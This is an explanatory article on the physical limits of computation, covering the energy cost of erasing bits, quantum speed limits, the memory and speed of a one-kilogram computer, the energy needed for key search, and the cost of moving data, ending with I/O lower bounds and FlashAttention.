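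If the piston moves in quickly, the compression takes more than kT ln 2, and even the slowest expansion returns only kT ln 2. The rest is lost. Physicists measure this loss by the entropy production:

entropy production = heat released − entropy lost by the memory

with heat in units of kT ln 2 and entropy in bits. Slowly erasing a random bit gives 1 − 1 = 0. If a hurried erasure releases 3 units of heat, the entropy production is 2, and no later step can recover those 2 units.

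A computation can also lose energy when its logic is reversible. Suppose two chips hold copies of the same random bit and one of them erases its copy. The pair still has one bit of entropy, because the other chip holds the value. But the first chip has no access to that copy, so it must erase its bit as if it were random, which releases one unit of heat. The entropy production is the heat released minus the decrease in the pair's entropy, or 1 − 0 = 1. A machine with access to both copies could have reversed the copying and released no heat.

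Most data in a computer are copied or computed from other data. A program that erases them without using their relation to the other data loses at least kT ln 2 of energy for each random-looking bit, so the popular account is correct in this case. Recovering the energy in other cases would require the machine to turn cleared memory back into random bits, which serves no purpose in an ordinary computer.

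### The cost of speed and reliability

Moving a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed. If the bead travels a distance d in a time τ, the force is proportional to d/τ and the energy lost to friction to d²/τ. Halving the time therefore doubles the loss. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, proved that the least work W for completely erasing a random bit of this kind lies in the range

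ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var/(Dτ)

Var is the variance of the particle's position before erasure, and D is its diffusion constant, which measures how fast random motion spreads it out. Slow erasure can come close to the upper limit, and very fast erasure approaches the lower one. The best way to erase quickly is to push the particle just across the boundary, which halves the distance and cuts the friction loss to a quarter.

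For a bead like the one in the 2012 experiment, Var/D is about one second. Erasing the bit in ten seconds need not take more than 0.2 kT above the Landauer bound, but erasing it in a millisecond takes at least 500 kT, about 720 times the bound. Smaller memories take much less energy to erase at the same speed. By the same formulas, shrinking the bead and the traps by a factor of 1,000 reduces Var/D to a nanosecond. Better control would also help, since the procedure in the 2012 experiment lost 5.7 times as much energy as the best possible procedure.

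These formulas assume that friction is the only loss. According to *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024), the heat measured in real memory cells instead increases in proportion to how long the erasure takes. This is probably because a powered cell leaks current throughout the operation, so erasing more slowly would waste more energy.

Reliability adds to the cost of fast erasure. The formula above assumes that the experimenter can shape the forces on the particle at will, whereas real devices have only a few controls. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, let the experimenter only tilt the energy landscape and raise or lower the barrier. When the erasure is very fast, the least work is approximately

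W ≈ kT × Var/(Dτ) × q²/(Var + q²)

Here q, which sets the reliability, is a starting distance from the boundary on the wrong side. Only particles that start further away than q fail to cross, so for 99.9 per cent success, one particle in a thousand may start beyond q. In the memory that Cai and colleagues studied, the last factor is then 0.68. Full control would reduce it to 0.50, and it rises to 1 as success approaches 100 per cent. If Var/D is one second, erasure in a millisecond takes about 680 kT at 99.9 per cent success and approaches 1,000 kT as success nears 100 per cent.

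Near-perfect erasure can take far more energy for quantum bits than for classical ones. Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure*, proved that the Landauer bound is the same for both. But when they analysed erasure with a control field of a single frequency, the heat grew without limit as the success rate of erasing a qubit approached 100 per cent. Classical bits avoid much of this problem because they consist of many particles, such as the spins in a magnetic domain. The device pushes every particle slightly towards 0 at the same time, and the majority determines the bit's value. Adding particles makes a wrong majority less likely without lengthening the operation.

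### Entropy production as a measure of complexity

Theorists usually judge an algorithm by how many steps it takes and how much memory it uses, and a circuit by its number of gates and its depth, which is the number of layers of gates that must act one after another. Condon and colleagues propose also counting entropy production, because it measures the energy that a computation wastes and that cannot be recovered.

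In their model, a circuit has a fixed set of wires, and each gate acts on a few of them. Every gate has a heat function Q, which gives the average heat it releases for each possible input x, in units of kT ln 2. The second law allows a heat function only if, for every possible output,

Σ 2^(−Q(x)) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all the inputs x that lead to that output. An erasure gate turns both 0 and 1 into 0. It may release 1 unit for either input, or it may release 0.42 units for a 0 and 2 for a 1. The second version is best for a bit that is 1 a quarter of the time, and releases 0.81 units on average, exactly the bit's entropy. On a fair coin it releases 1.21 units and wastes 0.21. A gate that is tuned to the wrong inputs therefore wastes energy even if it works perfectly slowly.

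When the circuit finishes, every wire except those holding the answer must also be back at 0, including the wires that held the input. Without this rule, a circuit could seem efficient because it left behind data that would have to be erased later.

Condon and colleagues first compared two ways of computing the AND of n random bits, which is 1 only if all of them are 1. A tree combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A chain combines the first two bits, then combines the result with each remaining bit in turn. Both use n − 1 AND gates that keep their inputs and release no heat. All the heat comes from erasing the inputs and intermediate results. The entropy production is the sum of the entropies of the intermediate results and the final answer.

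In the tree, n/2 of these results come from only two inputs. Each is 1 with probability 1/4 and has 0.81 bits of entropy, so the waste grows in proportion to n. In the chain, the result after i inputs is 1 with probability 2^(−i). After ten inputs it is almost certainly 0, and erasing it takes almost nothing. The total waste never exceeds 2.2 units, however long the chain. For 1,024 inputs, the formulas give:

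| | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of AND gates | 10 | 1,023 |
| Heat released (units of kT ln 2) | 1,530 | 1,026 |
| Entropy production (same units) | 506 | 2.2 |

The tree wastes about 230 times as much energy as the chain but releases only 1.5 times as much heat. The factor of 230 matters only for a machine that recovers the rest of the heat.

The comparison also doesn't prove that shallow circuits must be wasteful, because it allows only one kind of AND gate and an erasure gate. With gates that can also run backwards, the tree can use Bennett's method. It computes the answer in 10 layers, uses about 10 more to clear the intermediate results without releasing heat, and then erases the inputs. This releases about 1,024 units and wastes practically none. Condon and colleagues say they know of no general theorem that a circuit of limited depth must produce a given amount of entropy.

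### Sorting

A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, gates that put two values in order. A comparator loses information because its output does not show which value came first. If both orders are equally likely, it must release one unit of heat. If the values nearly always arrive in the right order, a suitably tuned comparator can release much less.

Condon and colleagues analysed a sorting network that Kenneth Batcher published in 1968. Its number of comparators grows as n log² n, reaching 24,063 for 1,024 values. When the values are random bits, the waste grows only in proportion to n, although none of the comparators is reversible, because most receive such predictable inputs that they release almost no heat. When the values are distinct numbers in random order, many comparators still receive unpredictable inputs, and both the heat and the waste grow as n log² n. Sorting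 the numbers reduces the entropy by only log₂(n!), which grows as n log n.

Adding gates can reduce the heat. Tom Leighton and Greg Plaxton designed a network of about 3.72 n log₂ n comparators that sorts nearly every random list. Condon and colleagues put it in front of Batcher's network, which then almost always receives a sorted list. They tuned Batcher's comparators to release very little heat for values already in order and more for the rare exceptions. The total heat grows as n log n, the slowest growth possible. The combined network has more comparators than Batcher's alone, but its gate count grows at the same rate, n log² n.

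The advantage appears only for long lists. The proof allows one unit of heat for each comparator in the first network. At that rate, for lists of fewer than about 50,000 numbers, the first network alone releases more heat than Batcher's entire network would.

Circuits with more general gates and extra memory can avoid waste altogether. In the simplest case, each record has a one-bit key, and all records with key 0 must come first. The circuit first uses Bennett's techniques to produce the sorted records while keeping only the original list of keys. It then erases these keys one by one, from first to last. Before erasing the i-th key, it can calculate z, the number of 1s among the first i keys, by counting the 1s in the sorted output and subtracting those among the later keys, which it can still read. If all orders were equally likely, the i-th key is 1 with probability z/i, and the circuit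 sends it to an erasure gate tuned to that probability.

For the keys 1, 0, 1, 1, the four erasures release 0, 1, 0.58 and 0.42 units of heat, 2 in total. A list with three 1s and one 0 has four possible orders, so sorting it destroys exactly log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the circuit releases no more heat than that loss requires. But the circuit is large. For 1,024 records it needs about 526,000 erasure gates, 22 times the number of comparators in Batcher's network, and its depth grows at least in proportion to n. Condon and colleagues extended the method to sorting in general, also without releasing excess heat.

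The circuit with the fewest gates or the least depth therefore may not waste the least energy. A designer can reduce waste by arranging the work so that intermediate results become predictable early, or by clearing them reversibly, and by matching each gate to the inputs it will receive. Exact matching is hard. Condon and colleagues proved that finding the best heat function for a gate in a given circuit is NP-hard, and so is getting within a constant factor of the least heat. If a small fixed error is acceptable, however, the designer can run the circuit on random inputs and count how often each gate receives each combination of input values.

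### What depends on the model

The lower bounds on waste follow from the second law and hold for any gates of the given kind. The low-waste designs also assume that engineers could build a gate with any heat function the second law allows, which Condon and colleagues call a "spherical cow" assumption. Today's chips release far more heat than any of these limits requires.

All the results also depend on which inputs are likely. The chain wastes less than the tree when each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if each of 1,024 independent inputs is 1 with probability 1,023/1,024, the same formulas give a waste of about 850 units for the chain and 57 for the tree. This is because the chain's running result stays uncertain nearly all the way along, whereas the small groups at the bottom of the tree almost always give 1. Similarly, the zero-waste sorting circuits waste nothing whenever all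 orders are equally likely, but not when lists tend to arrive partly sorted.

The totals also assume that no copy of the input exists elsewhere. If one does, erasing the input removes no entropy from the world as a whole, so all the heat counts as waste. For 1,024 random bits, the tree then wastes 1,530 units and the chain 1,026.

Finally, the low-waste designs assume that gates work infinitely slowly. If the energy a gate loses to friction is inversely proportional to the time it takes, as in the erasure formulas, a deadline favours shallow circuits. The chain must run 1,023 AND gates one after another in the time the tree runs 10 layers, so each of its gates must work about 100 times as fast and loses about 100 times as much energy. If an AND gate loses one unit when it runs in a microsecond, and the inputs are fair coin flips, the chain wastes less than the tree only when the computation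 is allowed to take longer than about two milliseconds.

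## How fast can a given mass compute, and how much can it store?

A reversible computer can in principle waste almost no energy, but it must contain some. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can change, and the limit depends on the system's energy, whether or not that energy ever turns into heat. Since mass is a form of energy, a kilogram of matter has a maximum computing speed. The number of states the matter can be in limits its memory. Both limits are enormous, but even at the maximum speed, a kilogram of matter would take impractically long to try every possible 256-bit encryption key.

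### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs at least a time

t = h/4E

to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have. Two states are fully distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart, like the 0 and 1 of a reliable bit. With one joule, the minimum time is 1.7 × 10^(−34) seconds.

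A system with one exact energy never changes in any way that a measurement could detect. To change, its state must combine more than one energy. One can picture each energy as a clock hand whose turns per second equal that energy divided by Planck's constant, h, which is 6.6 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. The hands all start in the same direction. The system reaches a state fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands, each weighted by its share in the combination, cancel out. For example, two equally weighted hands with energies 0 and 2E have an average energy of E. The first stands still and the second makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes a time of h/(4E), they point in opposite directions and cancel.

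No other combination is faster. If x is the angle a hand has turned through, the hands cancel only when the weighted averages of cos x and sin x are both zero. For every x from 0 upwards,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Averaging both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π) × (average angle). The average angle after time t is 2πEt/h, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and t must be at least h/(4E).

The system with two hands only alternates between two states. A computer usually has to pass through a long sequence of different states, and for long cycles Margolus and Levitin found a minimum time of h/2E per state, twice the minimum for the two-state system. Each extra joule can therefore add at most about 3 × 10^33 state changes per second.

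Earlier theorems limited how fast a system can change by the spread of its energies instead of the average. They left open whether a system with little average energy but a huge spread could change arbitrarily fast, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem showed that it could not. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly, and a qubit whose state is even slightly random is never one of them.

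### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had already conjectured a similar limit, that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The argument assumes that a machine represents information by energy levels. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to divide into levels, and in a time Δt it can distinguish only levels at least h/Δt apart. It can therefore read at most mc²Δt/h bits in that time. This comes to 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, which Bremermann rounded up.

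Critics objected that this is a misreading of the uncertainty principle. A spread of energies limits how fast a system changes, not how fast someone can measure its energy. The Margolus-Levitin theorem doesn't depend on that misreading, and it leads to a limit of the same form that is four times as high for a single change of state.

Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. Chess has around 10^120 possible sequences of moves, far too many for that computer to examine. A search over 300 yes-or-no variables has 2^300 cases, and just reading the variables in each case would mean processing about 6 × 10^92 bits, more than half of the computer's limit. Bremermann concluded that "sheer speed" would not overcome the difficulties of pattern recognition and automated theorem proving. Computers have since become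 very good at both, using methods that do not examine every case.

### A computer of one kilogram and one litre

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the limits for a computer with roughly the mass and volume of a laptop. By E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 joules. If every joule takes part in the computation, the maximum speed is

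4E/h = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

An operation here is a change, such as flipping a bit, that is undone when repeated. Operations that cycle through many states are half as fast. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second. A thousand gates with a thousandth of the energy each run a thousand times more slowly than one gate with all of it, so together they perform the same number.

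For the memory, Lloyd calculated the machine's maximum entropy. With a given energy and volume, entropy is greatest when the matter has turned into light and other fast particles in equilibrium. Counting only light, the energy in a volume V at temperature T is 7.6 × 10^(−16) × VT^4 in standard units. One litre with 9.0 × 10^16 joules therefore has a temperature of 590 million kelvin. The entropy of light is 4E/3T, so

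number of bits = 4E ÷ (3kT ln 2) = 2.1 × 10^31

Including other kinds of particle would change this figure only slightly, since it would take 10,000 times as many kinds to raise it tenfold. The figure is about 11 orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for the same mass and size.

Lloyd compared the machine to "a little piece of the Big Bang" because using all the memory would mean turning all the matter into radiation and plasma at nearly a billion degrees. It would contain as much energy as about 21 million tonnes of TNT. The program would determine the machine's exact state at each moment, but the machine would look like a fireball to anyone who didn't know the program.

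It would also have to get rid of its errors. If it radiated the erroneous bits from its surface, it could tolerate fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

A kilogram of ordinary matter contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. Lloyd estimated that if each nucleus stored one bit and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the kilogram could carry out at most 10^40 operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the limit for the fireball, because nearly all the energy remains in the form of mass and can't be used for computation.

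### Black holes and the cost of errors

In the fireball, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so the machine would have to do most of its work in parallel. Compressing it shortens the distance signals travel. One kilogram compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10^(−27) metres becomes a black hole. Lloyd calculated that it could store 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes, and perform the same 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Any bit could influence any other in roughly the time a bit takes to flip. But the black hole would evaporate in about 10^(−19) seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Its radiation would have to carry the answer, and nobody knows how to program such a system.

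Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, added the resources that error correction takes. They measure the length of a computation by 4Et/h and its memory by the number of clean bits it uses, including those that absorb errors. If each of t steps has a small probability ε of error, error correction uses up about

t × ε × log₂(1/ε) clean bits

A program of 10^20 steps with one error per 10^10 steps would use 3.3 × 10^11 clean bits, or 42 gigabytes, even if its data filled only a few kilobytes. In this accounting, memory grows in proportion to running time. An ordinary machine can clean the bits and reuse them, using at least the Landauer bound of energy per bit each time, so the energy it needs grows instead of its memory.

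A black hole can tolerate fewer errors per operation because it performs far more operations in its lifetime than the number of bits it can hold. For one kilogram, the formula allows roughly one error in 10^15 operations, and larger holes would have to be more reliable. Reilly and Lloyd consider this level of reliability physically intractable. Decoding the answer from the radiation may also take an impractical amount of computation.

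### More operations than distinct states

The theorem behind Lloyd's speed limit restricts only how often a system can change to a fully distinguishable state. Lloyd assumed that every logical operation needs such a change, but in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer that does not satisfy this assumption.

In Jordan's design, a row of qubits tracks progress through a program of G logic gates. One qubit is 1 and the others are 0, and each time the 1 moves along the row, the next gate acts on the data. Quantum mechanics allows the 1's position to spread out like a wave. Jordan made the wave about as wide as the program and added idle positions at both ends. At the start the wave covers only idle positions, so no gate has acted. At the end it has moved past the program, and in a worked example the chance that all the gates have acted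 is at least 88 per cent. On the way it passes through about three fully distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or a billion. The number of gates per second for each joule therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017) makes a related argument with a one-qubit example, which also uses states that are not fully distinguishable.

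So 5.4 × 10^50 is not a proved maximum for every possible computer. Jordan doubts that physics allows unlimited speed, but argues that a proof would need another assumption, such as limits on qubit density and signal speed. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point. In Jordan's design, raising the speed without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger interactions between qubits, and nobody knows whether the design can withstand noise.

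The extra assumptions give a rough limit for ordinary matter. If qubits are at least an atom's width apart, about 10^(−10) metres, light takes at least 3 × 10^(−19) seconds to travel between neighbours. A kilogram containing 10^25 qubits could then perform at most about 10^43 two-qubit operations per second, even if energy set no limit.

### Searching through 2^n cases

If Lloyd's machine could test one case per operation, it could test 1.7 × 10^58 cases, or about 2^193, in a year. Searching all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key would then take around 7 × 10^18 years, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe. A real search would take longer, since testing an encryption key takes thousands of operations.

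The extra speed helps little, as a comparison with a smaller machine shows. The table gives the largest n each machine could handle in a year with each of three methods. The second machine is 10^35 times as fast as the first.

| Steps per second | 2^n steps | 2^(n/2) steps | n^3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^15 | 77 | 154 | 56 million |
| 5.4 × 10^50 | 193 | 386 | 2.6 × 10^19 |

A polynomial-time method can solve problems that are too large for exhaustive search on any hardware. A 10^35-fold improvement in hardware lets exhaustive search handle only 116 more binary choices in the same time, while it multiplies the n that the n^3 method can handle by 460 billion. A laptop that takes a billion steps per second could run the n^3 method at n = 256 in 17 milliseconds.

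Halving the exponent of an exponential algorithm also doubles the largest n that either machine can handle, which helps the slower machine more than making it 10^23 times faster would. Some problems allow such savings. For example, 3-SAT has algorithms that take far fewer than 2^n steps.

These conclusions do not depend on closing the gap that Jordan found. If the true maximum speed were 10^20 times Lloyd's figure, exhaustive search could cover 66 more binary choices. If it were the 10^43 operations per second estimated for ordinary matter, exhaustive search could cover about 26 fewer.

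### Quantum search

In 1996, Lov Grover published the quantum method that searches N candidates in about √N steps. It starts with all candidates equally likely. Each round makes the right one slightly more likely to appear in a measurement, and after about 0.79 × √N rounds it almost certainly will. A 256-bit key would take 2.7 × 10^38 rounds instead of up to 1.2 × 10^77 trials. If Lloyd's machine could put all its energy into running these rounds one after another, with one operation per round, the search would take half a trillionth of a second.

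Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, calculated the least energy that each kind of search requires. An ordinary classical machine erases about one bit per trial. To find an n-bit key with probability P in time t, it needs at least

2^n × P × (kT ln 2 + h/4t)

plus a small amount to set up its memory. The first term in the brackets is the Landauer bound and the second comes from the Margolus-Levitin theorem. For a certain result on a 256-bit key, the erasures alone take 3 × 10^54 joules, even at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. All the light the Sun has yet to emit would give a classical search about three chances in a hundred billion. If the search may take five billion years, the second term adds only 10^26 joules, so for ordinary computers heat is a much tighter limit than speed.

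A quantum search is reversible apart from preparing the qubits, reading the answer and correcting errors. Riedinger derived a different lower bound for it:

W ≥ √(2^n × P − 1) × h/(2πt)

where W is the energy that must be available to run the search. A proposed machine, called a ballistic search, comes extremely close to this bound. It lets the qubits evolve under one constant interaction until they reach the answer. For a 256-bit key, energy multiplied by time would have to be about 56,000 joule-seconds, so a one-second search would need roughly the energy in a phone battery.

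Practical machines would need more energy. Grover's method switches repeatedly between two operations, and the control signals must oscillate at least as fast as the switching. Fast signals require energy, which raises the minimum to about π times that of the ballistic search. Noise can add much more, because correcting each error releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. If a room-temperature machine had to correct one error per round, a 256-bit search would release 8 × 10^17 joules of heat, more than ten trillion times the phone battery's energy. Riedinger leaves error correction out of the bound because physics sets no minimum error rate.

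The bound also assumes an interaction that picks out the right key directly. A real machine would have to build that interaction from the many gates needed to run the cipher. Riedinger concludes that keys must be about three times as long to be as secure against quantum search as against classical search, with 394 bits replacing 128 and 667 replacing 256. These lengths are for an attacker limited only by fundamental physics, so they do not show that any machine engineers know how to build threatens a 256-bit key.

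In the most extreme case Riedinger considers, all the matter within our cosmic horizon is converted into energy and the search runs for 10^14 years, until stars are expected to stop forming. A quantum search using Grover's method could then find keys of up to about 830 bits. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a reversible classical search with the same energy and time could test about 2^415 keys, so Grover's method roughly doubles the length of key that can be found.

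### Are the limits too far away to matter?

Engineers run into most problems long before they reach these limits. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^(−16) joules per operation. At that energy, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow a change of state in 1.7 × 10^(−18) seconds, but one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip lasts 200 million times as long. The limit is therefore very loose for a chip designer. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) distinguishes loose limits from tight ones and describes how engineers got around some earlier limits.

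The limit on a one-kilogram computer is too distant to help predict how fast computers will be in ten years. Lloyd calculated that reaching it would take 250 years if computers kept improving at the pace of the late twentieth century, but he thought that pace was highly unlikely to continue. A distant limit also doesn't make any particular improvement likely, since manufacturing difficulties, heat or cost could stop progress much sooner.

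Even a very loose limit on speed is informative for exhaustive search. If the only known method for a problem tries 2^n cases, a computer a thousand times faster raises the largest solvable n by only about ten, and nobody will solve a typical instance with n = 1,000 by building a faster computer. Someone may still find a method that needs far fewer steps. Ruling that out would take a proved lower bound on the number of steps, which can't be derived from the machine's energy.

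## What does it cost to move data and heat?

On current chips, fetching two numbers from main memory can take tens of thousands of times as much energy as adding them, so the number of operations in a program is often a poor guide to the time and energy it uses. Heat also has to move, because a machine produces it throughout its volume but can release it only through its surface.

### How far a signal can go

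Light travels about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock. A request has to reach the memory and the data have to come back, so even at the speed of light, the memory must be less than 5 centimetres away for the data to arrive within one cycle. Signals in a chip's wires are much slower and can take nearly 50 cycles to travel 4 centimetres. Markov notes that one cycle is now far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip.

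In *How fast can a serial computer be?*, Demmel imagines a machine that performs 10^12 operations per second, one after another, and fetches one number from memory for each. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in the time each operation takes, so all the memory would have to be within that distance of the processor. If a terabyte of memory filled a flat square 0.3 millimetres wide, each byte would have a space about 0.3 nanometres across, the size of a small atom. Real computers reach such speeds by doing many operations at once and by keeping the data they use most in caches, which are small memories next to the processor.

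At a fixed density, N bits fill a volume proportional to N, so the distance to the furthest bit grows as the cube root of N. Access time therefore grows at least as N^(1/3), and eight times the memory means twice the distance. ACCU's *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* considers an extreme case, a memory of 2^100 bytes that stores one bit per silicon atom. It would fill a ball about seven metres across, and a round trip to the furthest bits would take about 25 nanoseconds at the speed of light. As memories get larger, access time eventually grows faster than the cube root, because the holographic bound makes the maximum information in a region proportional to its surface area.

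Standard analyses of algorithms ignore the physical limits on moving data and heat. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) points out that these analyses assume reaching an item takes the same time however large the memory is.

Distance also limits how much parallel processing can help. Suppose processors fill a three-dimensional grid, and in one step each can perform one operation and send a signal to its neighbours. In t steps a signal can pass about t processors in any direction, so the answer can depend on at most about t^3 processors. Each has performed at most t operations, for a total of about t^4. A task that needs T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) steps, or T^(1/3) on a flat chip. For 10^12 operations, that is roughly 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 on a flat chip. Markov, who takes this result from a 1988 paper by Fisher, considers it one of the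 few reasonably tight limits on computation. Models that ignore distance allow far greater speedups. In some, the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices grows only as the logarithm of their size.

### Getting the heat out

Packing processors closer together shortens the distances data must travel but concentrates the heat. Suppose a cooling system can remove 100 watts through each square centimetre of surface. A cube L centimetres wide can release 600L² watts. If its circuits produce 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, the cube can be at most 0.6 centimetres wide. A cube ten times as wide could produce only 100 watts per cubic centimetre. Fins and internal cooling channels don't remove the limit, because the heat still has to pass through the surface that encloses the whole machine.

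From this, Earley (2020) derived in *Engines of Parsimony* that if each operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat, as erasing information does, the total number of operations per second can grow only in proportion to the machine's surface area A. Most of the interior of a large machine of this kind can't compute, although it can still hold memory.

Reversible computers can do better because each operation wastes less energy when it runs more slowly. Suppose each unit of volume performs r operations per second, and each operation wastes energy in proportion to r. A machine of volume V produces heat in proportion to Vr². Its surface can release heat only in proportion to its area A, so r can be at most proportional to √(A/V). The total speed, Vr, is therefore at most proportional to √(AV). Doubling every dimension of the machine makes an irreversible computer up to 4 times as fast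 and a reversible one up to 5.7 times as fast. Without the heat limit, the factor would be 8. Earley proved that no computer can exceed the √(AV) scaling, and at astronomical sizes gravity makes the limit stricter.

Heat has already changed how engineers build processors. According to Markov, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling. Manufacturers kept clock speeds roughly constant and put several processor cores on each chip, so programs had to divide their work among them to run faster.

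### Arithmetic is cheap and memory is far away

The table gives approximate energies for a recent chip. A picojoule is 10^(−12) joules.

| Action | Energy (picojoules) | Multiple of one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.02 | 1 |
| Read both from an 8-kilobyte memory beside the processor | 0.64 | 32 |
| Read both from a 256-megabyte memory on the same chip | 58 | 2,900 |
| Move both between opposite corners of a large chip | 77 | 3,850 |
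| Fetch both from main memory on another chip | 1,300 | 65,000 |

Nearly all the energy of a memory access goes into moving the address and the data rather than reading the memory cell. Data movement takes a smaller share of the total energy on a general-purpose processor, because handling a single add instruction takes about 80 picojoules. Chips designed for one kind of calculation avoid most of that overhead, so data movement takes a larger share of their energy. In a talk at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of the chipmaker AMD said that data movement takes up to 90 per cent of the power used by the high-bandwidth memory in AI systems. Jon Peddie Research's *Micron and Qualcomm chase memory differently* quotes an engineer at Rambus, which sells memory chips, as saying that graphics processors (GPUs) use more than half their power moving data to memory.

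Recomputing a number can take less energy than storing it. Writing a 16-bit intermediate result to main memory and reading it back takes about 640 picojoules. If the result is a sum of 256 products whose inputs are already on the chip, recomputing it takes about 41 picojoules, a sixteenth as much.

### The Hong-Kung bound

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The standard method finds the entry in row i and column j of the product C = AB by multiplying each number in row i of A by the corresponding number in column j of B and adding the results. Computing all of C for n × n matrices takes n^3 multiplications in any order, but the order has a large effect on how much data must move.

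Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, analysed a machine with a fast memory of M words, each holding one number, and an unlimited slow memory. The machine can operate only on words in the fast memory. They proved that standard matrix multiplication must transfer on the order of

n^3 ÷ √M

words between the two memories.

For n = 10,000 and M = 1,000,000, this comes to about a billion words. A careless program might compute C one row at a time, keeping the current row of A in fast memory. B has 100 million entries and does not fit, so the program would have to load all of B again for each of the 10,000 rows, for a total of a trillion words.

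In *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017), Smith, Lowery and colleagues found the exact leading term, 2n^3/√M, or 2 billion words in this example. Their proof divides the calculation into stretches in which the machine reads 2M words. With the M words already in fast memory, the machine has at most 3M words to work with in each stretch.

The n^3 multiplications can be represented as small cubes that together fill a large one. The small cubes from one stretch cast shadows on three walls of the large cube, and these shadows correspond to the entries of A, B and C that the stretch uses. By a theorem in geometry, the number of small cubes is at most the square root of the product of the three shadow areas. Since these areas total at most 3M, their product is largest when each is M. A stretch can therefore include at most M^(3/2) multiplications, which is a billion in the example.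 A trillion multiplications therefore take at least 1,000 stretches of 2 million reads each.

A rearrangement called blocking comes very close to the bound. The program keeps a 999-by-999 block of C in fast memory. It reads 999 numbers from a column of A and 999 from a row of B, multiplies each number from A by each number from B, and adds the products to the block. Each round does almost a million multiplications for only 1,998 reads, and the data fill 999,999 of the million words of fast memory. After 10,000 rounds the block is complete. The roughly 100 blocks together take 2 billion reads, plus 100 million writes for the result. At 650 picojoules per word, the transfers take about 1.4 joules, compared with 650 joules for the careless program, which does the same arithmetic.

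Quadrupling the fast memory halves the transfers for matrix multiplication, but some tasks benefit much less. Hong and Kung proved that the fast Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, needs at least on the order of n log n ÷ log M transfers, so squaring M, the number of words in fast memory, only halves this minimum. Adding processors doesn't remove the need for transfers. A formula in *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) implies that if 100 processors with a million words of fast memory each shared the multiplication above, each would still have to exchange at least 2.5 million words.

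The bound applies only to the standard method. *The I/O Complexity of Hybrid Algorithms for Square Matrix Multiplication* explains that it holds even if the program recomputes intermediate values, but methods that use fewer than n^3 multiplications have their own bounds.

### FlashAttention

A transformer's attention step calculates a score for every pair of positions in a text. Standard programs write this whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, write the weights to main memory, and read them again to calculate the weighted averages. On Nvidia's A100, main memory delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth the rate of the small on-chip memories.

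In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) removed most of this traffic by applying blocking to attention. Their program processes the text in blocks and never writes the full table to main memory. Each weight is a share of a total over all positions, which is not available until the last block, so the program keeps a running average and a running total and updates both after each block. Suppose the first block contains the values 10 and 40 with unscaled weights of 2 and 1. Their average is 20 and the total weight is 3. If the next block contains the value 4 with weight 5, the new average is (3 × 20 + 5 × 4)/8 = 10, exactly the weighted average of all three values.

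Training needs the attention weights again in the backward pass, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. In a test with the language model GPT-2, this raised the arithmetic by 13 per cent, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP. But traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the program ran 5.7 times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Many earlier methods approximated attention to reduce the arithmetic, but often ran no faster because they did not reduce memory traffic. Some of them were faster than FlashAttention on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens, because its arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

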